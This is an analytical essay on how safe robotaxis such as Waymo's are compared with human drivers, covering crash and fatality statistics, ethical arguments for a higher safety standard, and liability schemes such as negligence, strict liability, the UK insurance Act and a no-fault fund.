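Waymo's measured safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars there with human drivers who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in the same area at 1.27. Waymo increases its figure to account for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area and made neither adjustment. Both choices are defensible. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's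 injury crash rate in San Francisco was about a quarter of the human rate.

Part of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't account for the whole difference, because Waymo also had far fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, and neither includes much bad weather. Waymo's also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash that Waymo's comparison would exclude both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto US 101 near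 the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

### Who caused the crashes

Waymo's multiples are based on every crash its cars were in, regardless of who caused it. A company's liability and reputation depend more on the crashes it causes, and Waymo's record looks even better on those. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

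In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody hit it from another direction, and it was stationary in half of those. Two, including the crash on US 101, involved no contact with the Waymo. Fault was mixed or unclear in the last four. One of these, the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, was the only case in which a moving Waymo ran into another vehicle or a pedestrian and could plausibly have been partly responsible.

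Most of Waymo's apparent mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. Cruise's car had instead driven off with a woman underneath it.

The crash types in Waymo's data fit this account. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Better software can prevent only some of the crashes caused by a driver behind who isn't looking. However, the descriptions of these crashes come mostly from Waymo, and a court might take a different view of some of them. For example, it might assign part of the blame to a car that was hit after stopping where no taxi would stop.

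### Why the evidence on deaths is thin

Public reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos up to June 2026. The San Francisco pile-up of January 2025 began when an SUV ran at high speed into cars waiting at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes Brad Templeton, who once advised Waymo, as saying the company was "apparently not at fault". The pedestrian in Dallas died in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover and in a city those figures leave out.

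Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and human drivers in the same cities would have been in about six over that distance. Teoh and colleagues counted each vehicle in a fatal crash, and found that human drivers in those cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Comparing Waymo's two crashes with the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles makes its record look worse than it is, because that rate counts deaths instead of vehicles. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure rises by one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash.

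Two fatal crashes, against the six expected of human drivers, give a multiple of 3. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.8 to 25, so on fatal crashes alone we can't rule out that Waymo is slightly worse than human drivers. The calculation is rough, because the benchmark comes from 2021 to 2024 and from a different mix of cities, and we may have missed fatal crashes that got little coverage. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for one to be statistically meaningful.

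A fleet with two fatal crashes would have to drive about 286 million miles to show parity with this human rate, according to the extended rule of three. At the end of June, Waymo was a few weeks of driving short of that. If the Dallas crash also counts, the requirement rises to about 352 million miles.

Counting only the crashes that Waymo caused changes the result. Waymo's count would be zero, because none of the reports attributes a death to its car. The human benchmark would also have to be lower, because human drivers do not cause every fatal crash they are in. If they caused half, they would have caused about three over Waymo's distance, and a fleet that was only as safe as they are would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none. That just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it depends on an assumed half and on findings of fault that no court has tested, and it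 would no longer hold if a Waymo caused one fatal crash.

The multiple of 19 for serious crashes may not apply to deaths. Waymo's figures for each city imply that two of its three serious crashes happened in the San Francisco area and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so the two fatal crashes may be among these three. Among human drivers, about a tenth of crashes this serious are fatal. Waymo may have been unlucky, or its cars may prevent serious injuries better than they prevent deaths, especially when another driver hits them at high speed.

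Waymo has also tested its software in simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that Waymos will not cause the kinds of crashes that people cause by speeding or driving drunk. The simulations can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because they started with crashes that humans had caused.

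### Tesla and other companies

A similar calculation isn't possible for any other American company, because a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles.

Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Its service was much smaller than Waymo's, and it removes nearly all the important details from its reports, including the description of what happened. Human drivers have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles on city streets by the IIHS count, so 2 million miles without one would be enough to show that Tesla's robotaxis are at least as safe as human drivers on injuries. To show this, Tesla would have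 to publish its mileage and say how much of it the cars drove with an employee on board to supervise.

Over the same months, Amazon's Zoox had five crashes with reported injuries, and May Mobility had two. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from turning, and it hit a fire hydrant. Baidu announced in February 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government does not release crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about self-driving car crashes.

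Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' cars are. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's driverless cars were probably the main cause of 22 per cent of their reportable crashes, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo's. The crash counts are small, and Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, but officials who license a new company have no reason to assume it will be as safe as the best one.

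### Which tests Waymo passes

On injuries, Waymo is clearly safer than human drivers. Human drivers' rate of injury crashes is 5.6 times Waymo's, and the multiple must be higher for crashes that Waymo causes. This exceeds the multiple of 1.75 to 2.5 needed to offset a company's larger payouts. It also exceeds the average injury ratios in the acceptance surveys, which were 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea. Even the low end of Waymo's interval, 4.8, is above both averages. A multiple of 5.6 would not offset the 23-fold difference between a typical settlement and a minimum insurance policy, if the company were held to that comparison.

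Whether Waymo has reached Koopman's factor of 10 depends on the type of crash. The estimate for serious crashes is 19, but its interval extends down to 7. The estimates for all injuries and for airbag deployments are clearly below 10.

Waymo has not conclusively passed even the easiest test for deaths, which is to kill fewer people per mile than human drivers would. It probably does, given how few serious crashes it has and how rarely it causes them. According to acceptance surveys, self-driving cars would have to be around five times as safe as human drivers on deaths. Waymo could be anywhere from 0.8 to 25 times as safe, so whether it meets that requirement is undecided.

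The uncertainty will matter more as the fleet grows. At ten times Waymo's mid-2026 mileage, human drivers would have about 23 deaths a year. Waymo would have about one with a multiple of 19, and seven or eight with a multiple of 3. It would be saving lives in either case, but with the smaller multiple it would be in the news for a death every six or seven weeks.

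## Whether a company should be held to a higher standard

Juries, regulators and survey respondents often demand more of a self-driving car than of a human driver, and sometimes more of a company than of a private person. They may have good reasons, or they may be letting people die in ordinary crashes because of a prejudice.

### The case for treating every death alike

The argument against a higher standard has three premises:

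1. A road death is equally bad whoever causes it.
2. Once AVs are even slightly safer than human drivers, every mile they take over reduces the expected number of deaths.
3. Demanding a larger margin before release delays those miles.

If all three are true, a higher standard costs lives and officials should not impose one.

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares a policy of releasing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver (about 1.1 times as safe) with policies of waiting until they are 75 per cent safer (4 times as safe) or 90 per cent safer (10 times as safe). It projects road deaths in 500 possible futures, which differ in how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people drive. In the long term, the 10 per cent policy saved the most lives in every future, often by more than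 half a million, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In the short term, it saved the most lives in nearly all of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures in detail.

| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
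| Safety at release, against human drivers | 10 per cent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until AVs drive 80 per cent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting costs 520,000 lives in this comparison. The early cars improve with use and are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, but most of the gap comes from uptake, because by 2040 they have already had 20 years to spread. That assumes people will buy a car that is barely safer than the average driver, although only 11 per cent of the people Shariff and colleagues asked would even ride in one. (Kalra's spouse had also co-founded an AV company, Nuro, though RAND says neither he nor the company influenced the work.)

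The totals also assume that early deaths do not turn the country against AVs. By rough arithmetic from RAND's figures, each year of delay leads to about 26,000 more deaths, averaged over the 20 years. If a backlash kept AVs off the roads for five years, early release would still save around 970,000 people, far more than waiting would. But if the backlash lasted until 2070, early release would save almost nobody. Assuming that waiting removed any risk of such a ban, early release would save more lives on average only if the chance of a ban was below about 47 per cent.

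Kalra thought the right standard probably lay between cars that are just safer than the average driver and cars that are nearly perfect, because a major backlash could cause the most deaths. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths can support a higher standard as a way to avoid a backlash. This argument plans around public anger without assuming that the anger is justified. Anyone who thinks it is misplaced should also try to change people's minds.

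Waymo, the leading company, has an injury crash rate 82 per cent below that of human drivers, so it has already passed the 75 per cent threshold for injuries. The argument about delay now applies mainly to newer companies, and to deaths, on which Waymo's record is still inconclusive.

The premise that all deaths count equally also has implications that most of its supporters would not accept. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, an essay on Brad Templeton's website, considers test cars that are 80 times as deadly as human drivers and kill 100 people in their first 100 million miles. If this testing let mature AVs replace a trillion miles of human driving a year sooner, they would kill 2,000 people where human drivers would have killed 12,500, so the reckless testing would save more than 10,000 lives. The essay does not recommend this, and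 argues instead for aggressive development with "reasonable prudence".

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that such reasoning exposes people to danger now in the hope that the technology will mature. Most people would agree with them that AVs should be at least as safe as human drivers from the start. But unless their only worry is a backlash, people who hold this view can't defend it by counting deaths. They need another kind of reason, which might also support a higher standard.

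### When the total falls but somebody's risk rises

In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025), the security expert Schneier quoted a forthcoming book on driverless cars, which objects that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial of a new cancer drug by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. This is a weak objection to counting deaths, because researchers do judge a drug by whether patients die less often with it than without it. But unlike patients in a trial, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi hasn't volunteered.

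Consent matters because a fleet of self-driving cars can reduce total deaths while putting some people in more danger. If it is unfair to raise one group's risk without its consent in order to make others safer, then a lower total is not enough to justify the fleet. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Goodall, who wrote that self-driving cars might be unacceptable if they killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though they would save 900 lives overall.

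Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives a starker example. He imagines a robotaxi fleet whose passengers never die but which triples the risk to pedestrians, many of whom can't afford a robotaxi. He uses a round figure of 40,000 American road deaths a year, of which 7,522 are pedestrians. With pedestrian deaths tripled and no others, the total would be 22,566. The fleet would have a safety multiple of about 1.8 and save more than 17,000 lives a year, but it would kill about 15,000 more pedestrians than human drivers do.

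A large enough multiple would ensure that a fleet killed fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but this is an inefficient way to protect pedestrians and works badly for smaller groups. On Koopman's figures, a fleet with a multiple above 5.3 would kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do even if everyone it killed was a pedestrian. For a group that accounts for 1 per cent of road deaths, the multiple would have to be 100 to guarantee protection. It is much simpler to compare each vulnerable group's risk with and without the fleet. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report that similarly recommends that no category of road user should face more danger than before.

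Waymo's record shows little sign of such a shift so far, since Understanding AI found only one collision of that kind in its review, the one in Santa Monica.

The philosopher Patrick Lin worries more generally that self-driving cars seem to trade some people's lives for other people's. If they cut annual deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived.

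Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that the decision should be judged by each person's risk when society makes it, not by who later dies. If a friend advises you to fly because flying is safer than taking a boat, the advice is good even if the plane crashes. A modern glued-in windscreen may occasionally delay a rescue and cause a death, but it is still in the interest of everyone who uses the car. Nobody can name the 4,000 in advance, and they too had a lower risk with AVs on the road than without them.

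Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin add the condition that no identifiable group's risk may go up. This condition needs some limit, because if groups are defined narrowly enough, the risk to at least one of them will nearly always rise. AVs might be safer for children in general but more dangerous for a child on a sled, which Koopman gives as an example of something a robotaxi's training might have missed. Banning a fleet for that reason would put all the other children at greater risk. It would be better to make the company fix the problem quickly.

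### What a company can foresee

People excuse a driver's split-second mistake partly because the driver had little chance to do better. A company has less of an excuse for the same mistake because it has months to plan and test how its cars will behave, and it profits from every trip.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's discussion of luck strengthens this argument, although they were writing about the people who use cars. Most drivers have let their attention wander or driven a little too fast, and nearly all of them harmed no one. A driver who hits a child is blamed enormously for the same lapse. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it absurd that luck should make so much moral difference.

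Luck matters much less for a large fleet. Suppose its software makes a certain mistake once in a million trips, and one in ten of those mistakes kills somebody. A company that provides 50 million trips a year can expect about five deaths a year from it. The company does not know who will die, but it can hardly blame the number of deaths on bad luck.

A company that can predict how many people its cars will kill may also predict how many deaths they will prevent. If it expects them to prevent twenty deaths for each one they cause, releasing them for that reason isn't careless. Profit doesn't set the company apart from a taxi driver or a haulage firm either, since they also make money from driving that puts others at risk.

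A company has time to plan, so we can expect it to take more care before release, but that doesn't establish how many times safer than human drivers its cars must be. Koopman and Widen point out that American carmakers, unlike companies in other life-critical industries, do not have to follow their own industry's safety standards. It seems fair to expect a company that can plan to follow them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit makers' liability, but they would still hold makers liable in cases like that of the Ford Pinto. As they describe it, the maker knew about a major defect but thought it too expensive to fix.

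### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and kills a woman on a crossing. Koopman and Widen's argument about such a case goes roughly like this:

1. A driver who kills somebody through negligence wrongs the victim, however many lives that driver has saved elsewhere.
2. A human who ran the light without a good excuse would be negligent.
3. Software should meet the same standard as a human driver, and its maker should answer for it when it fails.

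The company has therefore wronged the woman even if its fleet has halved road deaths. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Likewise, forty years of perfect driving would not excuse a man who ran a red light while drunk.

The ordinary standard of care for human drivers, applied to one crash at a time, is close to Britain's requirement that self-driving cars match careful and competent drivers. This standard can even help a company, because the company would not be negligent in a crash that no careful driver could have avoided.

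The Cruise crash of 2023 involved failures of both kinds. According to Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car could have stopped before it hit the woman only by reacting faster than an alert human. But any reasonable driver would have remembered running somebody over a few seconds earlier, and would not have driven on. By a human standard, Cruise was clearly at fault for dragging her and less clearly for hitting her. (Koopman also thinks the car probably broke a traffic rule by speeding up towards her while she was still in the crosswalk.)

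A defender of AVs could object that this way of judging crashes counts the software's failures but not the crashes it prevents. A robotaxi may make some mistakes that no human would, but avoid far more that humans make every day. Koopman accepts that the public will give little credit for crashes that don't happen. He imagines a fleet a thousand times safer than human drivers. It kills 40 people a year instead of 40,000, but each dies in a horrific crash that no human driver would have caused.

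All 40 families would have a just complaint, and the company would owe them compensation, an honest account of what happened and a serious attempt to prevent it from happening again. Taking the cars off the road, though, would prevent those 40 deaths and lead to 40,000 others. A wrong to one victim is a reason to hold the company liable, but a poor reason to require the whole fleet to exceed human drivers' safety by a larger multiple.

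Koopman would go beyond negligence. He thinks blame is mostly irrelevant, and that an AV should avoid every crash it reasonably can, including those that other people start, about as well as a competent commercial driver would. He and Widen describe an imaginary fleet whose cars are rear-ended twice as often as cars with human drivers. The company could blame the other driver every time without making anybody safer. Koopman's standard makes sense as a goal for engineers, but it is stricter than the one the law usually applies to motorists. A driver who fails to dodge somebody running a red light could perhaps have done better, but few people would say that she had wronged the other driver.

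### One fault in every car

A single crash can also be stronger evidence of future crashes when software was driving, because the whole fleet shares the software's faults. Officials therefore have a reason to react more strongly to an AV crash than to an ordinary one, even if the harm is the same.

Suppose a driving fault causes one death every 20 million miles. A motorist with that fault who drives 12,000 miles a year would kill somebody about once in 1,700 years. A fleet with the same fault that drives 208 million miles a year, as Waymo's did in mid-2026, would kill about ten people a year. Fixing the fleet's software would therefore save about ten lives a year, whereas taking away the motorist's licence would barely change the number of road deaths.

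One death doesn't prove that the software is faulty, because even a very good fleet will eventually kill somebody. How strongly a death suggests a fault depends on how far the fleet has already driven. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's software has a serious hidden fault. Sound software would cause one death per billion miles, and faulty software would cause 20, nearly twice the human rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after the first death are the original odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by how many times more likely faulty software was than sound software to have its first death after that many miles.

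| Miles driven before the first death | How many times likelier with faulty software | Chance that the software is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 16.5 | 65 per cent |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 25 per cent |
| 200 million | 0.45 | 5 per cent |

A death after 10 million miles is alarming and could well justify a suspension. If the first death came after 200 million miles, the officials would be more confident than they were at the beginning, because faulty software would probably have killed somebody much sooner. This comparison is based only on mileage, though, and the details of a crash may reveal more than its timing. If a car drives on with a person trapped underneath it, the fault is obvious without statistics. A major software update can also make the earlier miles less informative.

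Shared software also has an advantage. The essay on Templeton's website points out that when a human driver kills somebody, other drivers learn almost nothing from it, whereas engineers can correct one AV's mistake across the whole fleet. Officials should therefore restrict a fleet quickly when they find a fault that could recur, and lift the restriction quickly once the company has fixed it. They can do this only if the company shares its data promptly. The same would apply to a city that ran its own driverless buses, because the risk comes from the shared software, not from company ownership.

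A larger average safety margin offers only limited protection against such faults. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company reversed it, and that a power cut or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of cars at once. Testing updates on a few cars first would guard against defective ones more directly than a larger margin would.

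### Makers, users and the wish to punish

Someone has to answer for the deaths that remain, but not necessarily the maker alone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that full liability might discourage companies from developing self-driving cars at all. Since even a 5 per cent reduction in crashes would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States, they think governments have a strong moral reason to limit makers' liability. They would keep some liability because it encourages makers to improve their cars. Their case for a limit depends on liability being heavy enough to stop development, but Smith's estimate of 8 cents a mile for cars that halve crash costs suggests that ordinary compensation would not be that heavy.

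A second option is to require the user to watch the road and step in when necessary. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this is fair only if people can do it. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, so the user of a safer car would have to stay alert for a danger that might arise once in two million kilometres. If he missed it and the state blamed him, the state would be publicly accusing him of killing somebody through inattention when he had no real chance to prevent the death. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of defamation.

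They think users can fairly share the cost, though. Everyone who uses an AV takes a similar small risk of harming others, so all users should contribute to the damages through a tax or compulsory insurance, not just the one whose car happens to crash. A robotaxi company can do much the same by paying claims out of its fares.

Paying the victims may not be enough to satisfy people. The legal philosopher Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people naturally want to punish whoever is to blame for a harm, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more of the work. But a robot lacks the kind of mind that could deserve punishment. Its designers may not deserve it either, if they didn't intend the harm or recklessly ignore the danger. Whatever blame is left is shared among a large team. People will then want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, which Danaher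 calls a "retribution gap".

One way to close the gap would be to make senior managers answer for their robots, as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher sees three problems with this. Courts might punish managers for things they knew nothing about, and the threat of punishment might slow down useful inventions, including safer cars. The rule would also be hard to apply to scattered networks of developers with no clear hierarchy.

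Danaher's argument helps explain why people might demand more of AVs, but he does not use it to justify that demand. He fears that the public will pick scapegoats or lose respect for the law, though he also sees an opening for approaches to crime that rely less on retribution. There is some evidence for the desire to punish that he describes. Participants in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* wanted to punish AI systems and robots even though they thought this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies to Danaher that such feelings can't justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame, and that people should take moral responsibility for having them.

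The best-known AV crashes have not fully tested this, because people had done wrong in them. Uber's operator had been streaming a television programme, and Cruise left the dragging out of a federal report. The gap would appear if a car killed someone even though the company had tested it properly and told the truth. With nobody to punish, people might call on officials to suspend the fleet. In Wolff's account, blame helped to drive spending on Britain's railways in a similar way. If the crash had revealed no fault that was likely to recur, the suspension would punish nobody who deserved it, and some people would die in crashes with the human drivers who replaced the fleet.

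### Several conditions instead of one number

Koopman concludes that no single multiple can define acceptable safety. He proposes a list of conditions, all of which a fleet would have to meet. It must be no more dangerous overall than human drivers, must not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, must obey traffic rules unless it has a good reason not to, and must not drive in ways that could lead a human to lose their licence. Once a fleet met all the conditions, Koopman would not delay its deployment until it improved further.

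Under this approach, a fleet with a multiple of 2 could be acceptable and a fleet with a multiple of 4 unacceptable. In one of Koopman's thought experiments, AVs replace all human drivers and cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a car that was speeding and had run a red light. A fleet that killed 20,000 people a year, with fewer deaths in every group and no reckless driving, would meet his conditions on overall and group risk, although it would kill twice as many people as the first fleet.

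In practice, engineers would probably find such an obvious fault quickly, so the company could keep its cars away from schools until they had fixed it. The choice is harder if nobody knows how to fix or avoid the fault. If the only alternative was to go back to human drivers, enforcing the conditions would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, and Koopman does not say how many extra deaths would be acceptable.

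## Laws that change who pays and who answers for a death

A legislature can change what a death costs a robotaxi company, even if the cars get no safer, by deciding who pays the family first, who bears the cost in the end and what the family has to prove. These choices affect how safe a fleet must be before its claims cost no more than those against human drivers, and how much the company saves by preventing one more death.

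### Judging the software as a driver

A family that sues an AV company over its software may need experts to explain what was wrong with the design. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose a simpler legal claim. Legislatures would create the legal category of "computer driver", and the manufacturer would owe damages whenever the computer driver did something that would be negligent if a human did it. If a robotaxi ran a red light, the family could rely on the video without having to find the fault in the code. The company could still argue that the victim was partly to blame, as a motorist could.

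Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that a self-driving car would be compared with a reasonable driver, who is better than the average one. He would keep product liability for its usual role, and thinks using it for every minor crash would probably overwhelm the courts. Koopman and Widen also expect negligence claims to be cheaper to resolve in ordinary crashes.

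This proposal would hold the company to the same legal standard as a motorist, but courts might not reach the same results. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment put more of the fault on a self-driving taxi than on a human-driven one, although nobody had told them to apply a stricter rule to software. The proposal also doesn't limit damages. The company would owe nothing for a crash that its car could have avoided only by reacting faster than any human, so the rule gives it little reason to develop that ability.

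### A safety record as a defence

Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who thinks courts would accept a car twice as safe as human drivers, wants federal regulations to adopt that standard. He reasons that one operating system drives the whole fleet, so courts should judge its design by the fleet's record rather than the circumstances of one crash. If testing before release showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones, and the maker warned buyers about the remaining risk, families could not claim that the driving software was badly designed. The maker would still pay for crashes caused by broken hardware or programming errors.

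Geistfeld's rule would give a company credit for the crashes its cars prevent, which Koopman and Widen refuse to do. It is also the only one of these proposals that would put a safety multiple into law.

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, consider it too easy a test to require AVs to be twice as safe as conventional cars, since some forecasters expect AVs to prevent 80 to 90 per cent of crashes. They add that courts do not judge a product by comparing it with an obsolete one. A chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld accepts that the comparison with conventional cars suits only a transitional period.

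It would be hard to prove before release that a fleet was even twice as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 500 million miles without a death. California's new regulations require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy ordinary-sized cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Human drivers would have only about 0.15 injury crashes over those 100,000 miles, so a clean record would prove very little. Geistfeld's test would have to rely on minor crashes, simulations or much longer trials.

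### Paying the victim before settling the argument

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. To be paid, the victim's family has to show that the car at least partly caused the death, but not that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. It can refuse to pay an insured person who altered the software against the policy's terms or knowingly failed to install a critical update, but it can't refuse a pedestrian on those grounds.

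Once the insurer has settled the amount, it can recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the maker. So the family is paid before the insurer and the maker have their long technical argument about the software. The Act does not make that argument easier for the insurer to win. If the insurer can't prove a defect, it bears the cost and recovers it through premiums.

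When a car is privately owned, this protects the victim but leaves open whether owners or makers pay in the end. The second stage matters less for a company like Waymo, which develops the software and also runs the fleet, because it pays either way, through premiums or through a claim against it as the maker.

### The vaccine precedent

The United States has replaced most lawsuits over a beneficial product once before. In the 1980s, many parents sued the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they believed had given their children brain damage. Later research cast serious doubt on many of these claims. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court recounted that families filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability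 was 200 times its annual sales.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault compensation fund. A family has to apply to the fund before it can sue a maker. The family must show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that the maker did anything wrong. For certain injuries that appear soon after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. The Act set the payment for a death at $250,000, with no adjustment for inflation. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. Families can reject the fund's decision and go to court, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't sue over a vaccine's design.

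Abraham and Rabin note that at least one legal scholar has proposed a scheme for self-driving cars similar to the one for vaccines. Both save many people who will never know it and harm a few who can sue.

Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers because the country was about to lose its vaccine supply. There is no such emergency with robotaxis, because lawsuits are not driving AV companies out of business and ordinary compensation would take only a small part of a robotaxi's fares.

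Vaccine makers also often can't remove a rare side effect without losing the protection, whereas an AV company can often prevent a repeat of a crash by changing its software. A fund that weakened the incentive to improve would therefore do more damage for cars. A vaccinated child also gets some protection in return for the risk, while a pedestrian killed by a robotaxi may never have wanted to ride in one. Robotaxis may also have lowered that pedestrian's overall risk, though, by replacing worse drivers.

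It can be very hard to tell whether a vaccine caused an illness, but a robotaxi's cameras usually show what it hit, so a fund for AV crashes would save money mainly by avoiding arguments about fault.

### A fund for crashes

Abraham and Rabin have worked out such a fund in detail, under the name Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. It would pay for nearly all injuries and deaths arising from the operation of an AV. The main exceptions would be crashes caused by the owner's negligence, such as failing to install updates, and crashes to which the car hardly contributed, such as when a pedestrian stepped directly in front of it.

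A bereaved family would receive up to $1 million, depending on the heirs' ages and their relationship to the victim. Injured people would get their medical costs minus small deductibles, up to $1 million for lost wages, and up to $500,000 for lasting pain or disability. The family would claim through a car insurer, as homeowners do for federal flood insurance, and the fund would decide whether to pay. In return, the victim would lose the right to sue the maker for compensation. AV buyers could pay extra for higher limits.

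One reason for a fund is that lawsuits are expensive. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study which found that injured people in car cases received only 52 per cent of the money spent on their claims. A fund may save less than this suggests, because another RAND study estimated that a no-fault system would reduce such overheads only from 33 to 26 per cent. No-fault schemes, including the vaccine programme, have also attracted lawyers and disputes over eligibility.

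The proposal keeps punitive damages because Abraham and Rabin think a maker guilty of outrageous conduct has shown that ordinary payments were not enough to deter it. This exception matters a great deal for safety margins because most of the verdict against Tesla was punitive. Under the scheme, a company in the same position would pay less in compensation but could still have to pay punitive damages.

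Abraham and Rabin would start the scheme only when AVs made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. The United States has nearly 300 million vehicles, so that would mean more than 70 million AVs, and Waymo had only about 4,000 in mid-2026. Counting vehicles rather than miles may also start the scheme too late. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 50,000 miles a year. If every AV drove that much and every other vehicle drove 12,000 miles, AVs would account for nearly three fifths of all miles by the time they made up a quarter of vehicles.

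### One death under four laws

Suppose a robotaxi fails to slow down for a man crossing a badly lit road and kills him. His family's losses come to $2 million, the median award in Smith's cases about deaths from negligent driving. There is a 60 per cent chance a jury would find that a careful human driver would have avoided him.

The table compares four laws. Strict liability here means the company must pay whenever its car causes a death, even if nobody was negligent. The cap limits damages to $1 million but still requires proof of negligence. The fund pays the full $1 million that Abraham and Rabin would allow. The last column divides the company's average cost by $400,000, the median settlement for a death caused by negligent driving.

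| Law | What the family must prove | What the family receives | Company's average cost | Safety multiple for equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careful human would have avoided the crash | $2 million or nothing | $1.2 million | 3 |
| Strict liability | The car caused the death | $2 million | $2 million | 5 |
| Negligence with a cap | A careful human would have avoided the crash | $1 million or nothing | $600,000 | 1.5 |
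| No-fault fund | The death arose from the car's operation | $1 million | $1 million | 2.5 |

The amounts leave out legal costs, which could change which law the family prefers. If a lawyer took a third of any award, the family would keep an average of $800,000 under negligence, less than the fund's guaranteed payment. The family would still do best under strict liability. It would do about as well in Britain, where the insurer would bear the risk of pursuing a case with a 60 per cent chance of success.

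The differences depend heavily on the crash. If the robotaxi had run a red light, the family would almost certainly win, and negligence would cost the company nearly as much as strict liability. If no human could have avoided the man, the company would pay nothing under negligence but would still pay the same amount under strict liability or the fund. A company whose software rarely makes mistakes that a careful human would avoid should therefore prefer to be judged like a human driver.

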